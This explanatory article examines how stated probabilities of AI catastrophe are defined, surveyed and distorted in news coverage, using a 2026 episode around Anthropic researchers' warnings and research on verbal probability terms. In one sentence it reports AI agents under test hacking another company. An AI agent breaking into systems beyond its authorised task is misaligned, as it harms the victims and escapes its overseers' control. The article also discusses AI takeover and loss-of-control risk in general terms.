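# Communicating probabilities and deep uncertainty about AI catastrophe to the public

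## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The term began among AI researchers and the people who argue with them online, and has since reached newspapers and broadcasters. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade". Two weeks later Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

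Risk communication studies how experts tell the public about dangers and how the public interprets what they say. It usually deals with subjects such as floods, medicines and earthquakes. Human extinction caused by AI fits poorly among these because there is no record of past cases, and if it happened, no one would be left to check the forecast.

The claim "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies which outcome counts, by what date, under what conditions, and where the 10% came from.

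### Outcome, period and conditions

P(doom) usually covers more than human extinction, and how much more depends on the speaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define these outcomes strictly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* Extinction means that no living member of the species remains, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose all meaningful influence over where civilization goes, with no realistic way of regaining it, which could happen even to a large, healthy and rich population.

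Evidence for one of these endpoints is not necessarily evidence for another, and their probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a researcher gives 4% to extinction and 15% to a future in which humans survive but AI systems run the world permanently. If she rules out every other kind of catastrophe, she can truthfully answer "4%" or "19%" when someone asks for her p(doom). Some people who use the term define it in ways that would surprise an outsider. According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on an effective altruism forum, many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under it.

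The meaning of a stated probability also depends on which causes of catastrophe it covers. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter mainly complains that the term could refer to an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction that results from a takeover, or the loss of all value. A war fought with AI-designed weapons might cause human extinction without an AI takeover.

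The meaning of a stated probability also depends on the period it covers. Some speakers mean the next five or ten years, others mean this century or any time in the future, and often they don't say. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% chance per decade would compound to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰), whereas a 10% chance over a century would be only about 1% per decade. Constant risk is unrealistic, since the danger depends on when much more capable systems arrive, but the arithmetic illustrates how much the period can matter.

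Even a stated date can be misreported. Hubinger's forecast covers the decade to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted his words correctly but a few lines later restated them as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which is a much stronger claim with the same percentage.

Conditions are the easiest of the four to overlook. Some people state a conditional probability, which is the probability of an outcome if some stated thing is true. They estimate the chance of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Others state an overall probability that already allows for the chance that neither arrives.

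Two people can also give the same overall figure while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. The other is certain it will arrive and thinks the chance of catastrophe would then be 10%. If neither sees any danger from less capable systems, both will say "10%" (0.2 × 0.5 and 1 × 0.1). Hearing that superintelligence was close would lead the first to raise her estimate, but not the second, who already assumes it is coming.

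A survey of AI experts from May and June 2026 shows how far period and conditions can move a number when the outcome stays put. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of a catastrophe, brought about by AI, that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a world of slow AI progress up to 2030, where AI is a capable assistant and no more, and for a world of rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These are the answers of the median expert, the one in the middle when all the answers stand in order:

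| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest figure is 125 times the smallest. The figure 1% appears twice, for a slow world by the middle of the century and for a fast world within about four years. Changing the outcome as well widens the range further. The same panel's median probability that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 was 62%. A journalist could report either 62% or 0.08% from this survey as the experts' estimate of AI disaster without misquoting anyone.

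### Where a probability comes from

The fourth thing is the basis of the number. People write probabilities from very different sources the same way, so the percentage alone doesn't show where a number came from.

The most familiar source of a probability is a frequency. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads in a year, out of a population of about 340 million, so the yearly risk for an American we know nothing else about is around 1 in 8,500. This calculation depends on choosing a set of similar past cases, which statisticians call the reference class. Here it is the whole population. If the person rides a motorcycle, motorcyclists are the better class and the risk is much higher. The choice rarely causes trouble for road deaths, because any sensible class contains plenty of cases.

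A physical model can provide a probability without any such record. When astronomers find a new asteroid, their measurements of its position contain small errors, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. They use the laws of gravity to project those orbits forward and calculate what share hit the Earth, giving more weight to the orbits that fit best. In February 2025, NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell to almost zero within days as astronomers made more observations. The asteroid's path had not changed. The 3% reflected the astronomers' uncertainty about that path, which they could quantify because they all accepted the same equations.

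There is no record of past AI extinctions and no agreed set of equations for predicting one, so a stated probability of AI extinction is subjective, meaning that it measures how strongly someone believes it will happen. A person's subjective probability that AI will kill everyone by 2036 is 10% if she finds this exactly as plausible as blindly drawing a red ball from a jar in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a probability of this kind. There is no standard way to calculate it, and each estimate reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, how well governments and companies will manage it, and how things might go wrong.

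Using a reference class to estimate the probability doesn't settle much either. One candidate is past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Another is encounters between a species and a far more capable one, which have often ended badly for the weaker side. Both comparisons have some merit. Most of the argument about AI risk is over which one to use, so a frequency calculated from either cannot resolve it.

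Subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 cannot give 5% to extinction by 2100, because extinction by 2036 would also be extinction by 2100. A speaker may have reasoned a good deal before giving a number, or hardly at all. She may also report either the probability her own arguments lead to or the one she settles on after allowing for disagreement from other well-informed people. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", but the second may be much lower if her own arguments point to disaster.

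The usual test of subjective probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them will happen. A single forecast isn't enough to judge calibration, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, dealt with vague forecasters by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

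One partial solution is to forecast smaller disasters that people will be able to count afterwards. Tetlock is part of a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms from AI that start at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. A good score would be some evidence about a forecaster's judgement of larger events, but it is hard to say how much, because forecasting eight billion deaths may depend on considerations that don't arise in the smaller cases.

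### Averages and spreads

Many of the figures that reach the public come from surveys that combine hundreds of subjective probabilities into one number, and the result depends on how they are combined. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which most people call the average, is the sum divided by five, or 21.6%. The one very worried expert pulls the mean far above the median, which would still be 5% if that expert had answered 15%.

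In surveys of AI researchers, the mean estimate can be much higher than the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 655 researchers estimated the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. The mean was 14.4% and the median was 5%, and a headline could accurately report either.

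Three quarters of the answers are at or below the 75th percentile, and the median is the 50th percentile. In the 2023 survey, the 25th and 75th percentiles were 19.9 percentage points apart. Since no answer can be below zero, the 75th percentile was at least 19.9%, so at least a quarter of the respondents put the chance at about 20% or higher.

The share of people who hold a view is easy to confuse with the probability they give, because both are percentages. In that survey, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. This does not mean researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 41% to 51%.

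Percentiles can also describe one person's uncertainty about a date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those years are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the forecast. Reporting only "2030" omits the one-in-four chance that it happens after 2034 or never.

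### Known odds and deep uncertainty

Economists and decision theorists often reserve the word "risk" for situations where someone knows the odds, as with a roulette wheel or the jar of 100 balls. If a second jar also holds 100 balls but nobody knows how many are red, a person who has to name a probability of drawing a red one might still say 10%, perhaps based on who filled the jar. She would give the same number for the first jar, but she knows less about the second, and one more piece of information about it could move her estimate to 2% or 60%.

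The second jar is still a simple case, because everyone agrees on what could be drawn from it. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or even the possible outcomes. Harford retells a story from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden about a big maker of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, it would have been of little use to them, because they had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

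AI catastrophe is more like the mainframe story than like roulette. Experts disagree about how advanced systems will behave and how soon they will exist, and there may be outcomes, good or bad, that nobody has thought of. A person can still hold a subjective probability and act on it, much as people decide whom to marry or whether to emigrate without known odds. But a 10% probability of AI extinction rests on far less knowledge than a 10% probability for a draw from the first jar.

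### From belief to later trust

A p(doom) figure begins as a belief, which may be much vaguer than a number, such as a sense that the danger is real and probably not below one in twenty. The speaker then puts the belief into words, such as "more than 10%" or "a serious risk", and usually drops some of its conditions. Listeners may take "doom" to mean extinction when the speaker meant loss of control, or treat 10% as practically nothing or practically certain. They could react with alarm, indifference, a demand for regulation, or suspicion that the speaker stands to gain from the warning. The figure can also affect whether they trust the speaker years later. A speaker who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is also giving a 90% chance that humanity will still be here, but listeners will judge that speaker's next warning by what they remember hearing.

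## How p(doom) figures reached the public

### From a forum to the newspapers

"P(doom)" began as a joke for people who knew the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. Its earliest known appearance is a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong in May 2009. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express, follows the New York Times in tracing the term to a Boston programmer that year. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about AI, with popularizing the term.

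For the next fourteen years such figures circulated mainly among people who already knew the arguments. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was asked on the forum LessWrong about human extinction from badly made AI. He replied that the probability was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Such an answer does little harm on a forum, because readers can ask what he meant.

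In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more capable language model than its predecessors, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google. He cited his age, but also warned that AI was becoming more dangerous. Reporters began asking researchers to put a number on the risk, and the answers soon caused confusion. On May 3 Fortune (2023) covered an interview with Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and gave his estimate as 10–20%. The Independent's headline that day gave 50%. Christiano had given 10–20% for an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, and 50% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within about ten years of building powerful AI, which could happen even if everyone survived.

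Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC in July 2023 that he put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%. Unusually, he explained some of his reasoning. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI would act against humanity on a large scale, either by itself or because people used it to do so. Multiplying those probabilities gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else.

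Some of the best-known warnings about AI in 2023 gave no probability. In May, several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. But by December, the New York Times was calling p(doom) the "morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley" (quoted in Shendruk).

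Company leaders kept making such statements without much public reaction or any uproar like the one in September. In May 2026, for example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an Oxford audience that there were still plausible scenarios in which AI had "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", NDTV reported.

### Five published figures

When the subject drew wide attention in September 2026, journalists looked for other people's numbers to compare with Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) cited Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another Axios article that week added Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence. The table gives a statement from each of the five.

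| Who | When | What he said | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024, BBC radio | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, interview | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Not defined | None |
| Elon Musk | March 2024, conference | About 10% or 20%, agreeing with Hinton | The end of humanity | None |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026, press report | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None |
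| Roman Yampolskiy | June 2024, podcast | Close to 100% | Superintelligent AI destroys human civilization | 100 years |

These p(doom) figures can't be used to rank people from least to most worried without guessing at missing details. Only Hinton's and Yampolskiy's figures came with a time period, and Axios left out Hinton's when it repeated his 10–20%. LeCun gave no number in the remark Axios quoted, and called any guess a wild one. Lists of p(doom) figures still tend to enter him at below 0.01%, next to a comment that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

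Yampolskiy's p(doom) figure varies from list to list, between 99.9% and 99.999999%, and Axios gives 99.99%. Taken literally, these figures mean that humanity's chance of escape is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 million, but most readers take them all to mean "certain".

The figures reported for Amodei and Musk vary too. One of the Axios articles gives Amodei's as "25%" and the other as "10%-25%". The wider range comes from a 2023 podcast, where he was describing the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, including through people misusing AI or states fighting over it. Axios gives Musk's figure as around 20%, while Shendruk lists it as 10–30%.

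Hinton has been the most open about how little basis these numbers have. According to Axios, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and passing on a gut feeling. In a BBC interview that Harford describes, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said that his own view put the risk above 50%, and that he lowered it to 10–20%, the figure newspapers print as his opinion, to allow for people who disagree with him.

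### The posts of September 8 and the days after

AI was already in the news that week. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. In an open letter the same month, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced research. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts both events and quotes a September 6 essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

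On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His thread accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the sentence that spread furthest, he wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that executives soften this when they talk to the press.

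Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that evening. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added his own estimate, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

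A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also wrote about the risk. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he said he was writing in a personal capacity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly "in the next few years". Within a few hours, three colleagues had given three different time frames. One of them had also included outcomes other than extinction, and one had given a probability.

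Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as quoted by the British radio station Gaydio. He was worried about superintelligence, which he thought could arise when AI systems build smarter versions of themselves.

By Wednesday, September 9, Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported more than 125 million, and Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reported 164.8 million later that week. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read it. Still, the story clearly reached people outside the usual audience. The Tom's Guide writer's mother texted her to ask why a researcher would say such a thing.

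We can only guess why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Harford suggests the timing, soon after the Hugging Face attack, or perhaps the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark". Hubinger's position may also have mattered. People who resign in protest often say alarming things about their former employer, but Hubinger was a senior employee who was staying, and he agreed publicly and gave a number. According to Axios, many people saw his reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

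Coxon responded to the charge that his own warning was marketing. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees don't own any of their shares until they have been there for six. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon did suggest closer coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, though he gave little detail.

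Coxon separated the present from the near future more clearly in interviews than in his thread. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* collects several of these interviews. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction at the moment, because current models were not intelligent enough. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He was describing a loss of control in 2027 and deaths later on, though a careless reader might think he had moved doomsday from the end of the decade to 2027.

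### Companies and politicians

The reports by Axios, CBS News and the Los Angeles Times that week quote no statement from Anthropic or OpenAI about Hubinger's number. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* said that the 10% was his personal view and that Anthropic had not officially assigned any probability to extinction. Other insiders published their own views. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, gave no percentage this time, but wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a more controlled pace of development.

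Hubinger's estimate entered British politics within a day. Darren Jones, who had been chief secretary to the former prime minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter asking Andy Burnham for a new multinational treaty on AI, Gaydio reported. When CBS News asked for a response to Coxon's claims, a government spokesperson did not mention Hubinger's estimate, but said the country's AI Security Institute was working closely with the companies and would continue testing their models.

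American politicians had begun to act on AI risk before the posts. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* lists several measures from that summer. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of AI companies in August to urge a pause, and had then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence until a regulator sets safety rules. He was also about to brief other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on auditing AI systems in the week of the posts, but legislators had written them well before. The posts gave these efforts a much larger audience.

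### October to December 2026

More people published figures that autumn, and some stated their conditions more clearly. In October Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put his p(doom) at 50% if someone builds superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a range of 5–50%. Pollsters had also begun asking the public for estimates.

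Coxon turned to politics. In early October, IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reported that he had proposed AI rules for New York City. On November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its San Francisco headquarters among protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. In an interview that day, published in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said that the problem was now "a political problem" and that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027.

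Meanwhile, his finances had also drawn attention. He had given up his Anthropic shares but still held a stake in OpenAI. At Stanford University on November 9, he called the stake "blood money" and said he was keeping it because "I like money, bro." After some ridicule, he promised to give its whole value to AI safety organizations.

By December heads of government had joined the argument. Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called for global safeguards and a line that nobody may cross, according to Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*. He relied on a briefing from the AI Security Institute, whose experts warned him, without giving a p(doom), that AI's capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. At about the same time, Amodei published a second part of his essay and set out what he wanted from legislation,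 according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*.

### What retelling did to the number

Hubinger's estimate fits in one short sentence that is easy to copy, but reporters and headline writers still changed the attribution, the probability and the time frame.

News reports distorted the time period more than any other detail of the forecasts. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036, while Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade". Axios opened its report on the three researchers by saying they all warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That matches Coxon's period and is close to Marks's, but it shortens Hubinger's by about six years. The Los Angeles Times made the same mistake in its summary, which said researchers at Anthropic estimated a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". The article itself correctly attributes the estimate to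 Hubinger alone and gives the period as "within the next decade". Shendruk made a similar mistake by writing "by 2030".

If the chance is exactly 10% over the ten years and the risk is the same each year, the chance by the end of 2030 is a little over 4%, so the error more than doubles it. At the same yearly rate, someone who believed in a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would have to give about 22% by September 2036. Hubinger didn't say how he spreads the risk over the decade, and his post gives no figure for the years to 2030, so his estimate for those years may be higher or lower than 4%. *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?*, an article on an Indian news site, got the date right in its headline.

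Some coverage also attributed the figure to the wrong person. L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced of a 10% probability that AI kills everyone within ten years. Coxon's post gave no percentage. The percentage and the period came from Hubinger, who had said "more than" 10%. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date to produce a forecast that neither man had made, although the summary under the headline attributed each man's words correctly.

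*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) drops "more than" from Hubinger's figure in its headline, which turns a minimum into an estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% can truthfully say that it is more than 10%, but reporting their view as 10% would badly misrepresent it. The article's summary also adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". This condition makes the figure more comforting, since it suggests that proper safeguards would remove the danger. Hubinger's post had no such condition, and his figure was for what he expects to happen, including whatever safeguards people manage to put in place.

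A few reports changed the nature of Hubinger's statement more than its figures. A summary in Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) said that "some experts" "privately fear" a double-digit risk, although Hubinger had published the estimate under his own name. Axios, in its article on how AI might kill everyone, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of this in the next decade. That phrase fits any probability above zero, and it omits the numerical estimate, which was the one thing Hubinger had added to years of similar warnings. The writer Cal Newport changed the statement most, with a headline saying that Anthropic had "threatened to kill billions of people". Hubinger was speaking for himself and forecasting something he works to prevent.

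Most of these slips are in headlines, summaries and opening lines, often directly above an accurate quotation. Only people who read the whole article, rather than scrolling past the headline, can correct them.

The meaning of Amodei's figure changed more slowly, over a year instead of a day. He told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but didn't say what that covered. A year later Axios quoted him correctly, but as an example of others who shared Hubinger's position, in a list that opens with Hinton's estimate for extinction. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei under that definition at 10–25%. A reader of her table would conclude that the head of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction as high as 25%. He may believe that, but he didn't say so to Axios or on the 2023 podcast.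 His estimate on the podcast also included wars and misuse, which most people could survive.

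## Words, numbers and both together

Hubinger described the danger with both a verbal probability, a likelihood given in words ("AI could kill all humans"), and a number (">10% within the next decade"). Coxon used only words. People who write forecasts for governments have argued since the 1950s over whether words or numbers work better.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) board that had drafted the estimate. A few days later, he recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other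 board members what they had meant. One had been thinking of about 20%, another of about 80%, and the rest were somewhere in between.

So some of the people who agreed on the sentence thought an attack was improbable while others expected one, and they hadn't noticed the difference. The signatories of a joint letter warning of a "serious risk" from AI could differ just as widely in the probability they have in mind.

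Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the phrases fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but soon saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their second table had five levels: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. Each had a margin of plus or minus 5 to 12 percentage points. Kent left "possible" out of the table and reserved it for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted no adjectives attached to it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

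Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that he was giving ordinary language a bogus precision. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss the exact meaning of a word however carefully the writer chose it. In a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

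Kent gave up on having his table printed in every estimate, but official scales came later. American intelligence agencies now have one with seven terms, in a directive called ICD 203, where "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also has seven. This is its likelihood scale as it stood for the 2007 report:

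| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The IPCC uses separate scales for the likelihood of an outcome and its confidence in a finding. Its likelihood terms overlap, unlike the ranges in ICD 203, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

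An official scale helps only readers who know which one the writer is using. A forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 11% would write "almost certainly not" by Kent's table, "very unlikely" by ICD 203 and "unlikely" by the IPCC scale. Most people who hear a warning about AI have never seen any of the three.

### How readers interpret the official terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how well the IPCC's terms work. Their 223 volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and 60% were students. They read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and, for each one, gave their best estimate of the probability its authors meant and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. One group saw only the words. A second group could open the IPCC's table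 whenever they liked. A third saw the IPCC's own numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

Without numbers in the sentence, people's estimates were too close to 50%. A quarter of people put "very likely" below 70%, although the IPCC reserves it for probabilities above 90%. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which should mean less than 10%, was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". When the sentence included numbers, the median fell to 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". Across all the terms, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

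The test sentences may have caused some of the confusion at the low end. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers reworded four of the IPCC's statements, and three of these became double negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But double negatives can't explain all of the confusion, because people also misjudged "very likely", which never appeared in one.

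Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Putting numbers beside the words helped again. According to a summary by Fordham University, adding numbers to the most extreme terms doubled the rate of interpretations that matched the IPCC's guidelines.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment with American intelligence reports and the ICD 203 scale. The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read statements, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. They saw the probability words alone, with a link to the official table, with a pop-up showing the numerical range, or with the range in brackets.

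The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the pop-up and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had a link or a pop-up used it even once.

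Participants who saw the numbers in brackets could copy them, and many probably did. The result still counts, because a reader who copies the right range has understood the writer. But the overlap was surprisingly low, at 66%. Even with the official range in the sentence, people partly relied on their own idea of what the word meant.

### Severity, direction and extremes

The number people infer from a phrase depends partly on the event it describes. The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Few outcomes are more severe than human extinction, so "a small chance" of it may suggest a larger number than "a small chance" of a minor accident. But people also consider how common they think an event is. They may take "a small chance" of going blind from a medicine to be smaller than "a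 small chance" of a headache, because blindness is rarer. These two effects work in opposite directions for AI extinction, and studies of climate and intelligence forecasts can't show which is stronger.

People may also give higher estimates when the event is described vaguely. In the 2009 study, they assigned higher numbers to "likely" in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a 4-meter rise in sea level. This is weak evidence because the sentences also differed in other ways, but Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define the event precisely before giving its likelihood, so "doom" would be too vague.

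Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in the 1990s that some phrases direct people's attention to an event happening and others to it not happening, even when both suggest about the same probability. They tested this by asking people to finish sentences. After "There is a chance of a flood, because", most people give a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain. After "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because", they explain why it won't happen. The choice of phrase can affect decisions. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though another group gave the two phrases the same numerical probability.

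*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the IPCC's vocabulary. In one experiment, 802 British people each read one of four statements about whether global warming would reach 3°C. Participants said whether the statement made them think of that warming happening or not happening, and how many climate scientists out of 100 they thought would agree with the statement.

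| What the IPCC supposedly said | Thought of it happening | Scientists expected to agree |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 34% | 42 |
| There is a small probability | 75% | 59 |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 79% | 62 |
| It is likely that it will not | 39% | 40 |

People may think scientists agree less about an "unlikely" event because people often use the word in conversation to contradict someone. If one person says there is a 50% chance of rain, someone who thinks it is 30% will tend to reply that rain is unlikely. An AI researcher who calls extinction "unlikely" might therefore seem to be disputing her colleagues' warnings when she means to repeat them.

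The numerical statement had much the same effect as "a small probability". Most people in this experiment took the number as a reason to think about the event happening, although *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* describes numbers as having no defined direction.

It is less clear whether direction changes how worried people are. The four groups in the table reported about the same concern. But in a later experiment by the same team, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". In an earlier computer game, players were less likely to evacuate an area when told a landslide was "unlikely".

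Some people go further and take "unlikely" to mean something that won't happen. In another of the 2025 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues showed people a graph of how many climate models predicted each amount of sea-level rise, and asked for an amount that was "unlikely". Sixty percent chose an amount that no model had predicted, compared with 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility". People who understood the graph did the same, so misreading it doesn't explain the result. Yet when the researchers asked directly for a probability, the average answer for "unlikely" was 24%, slightly higher than for "a small possibility".

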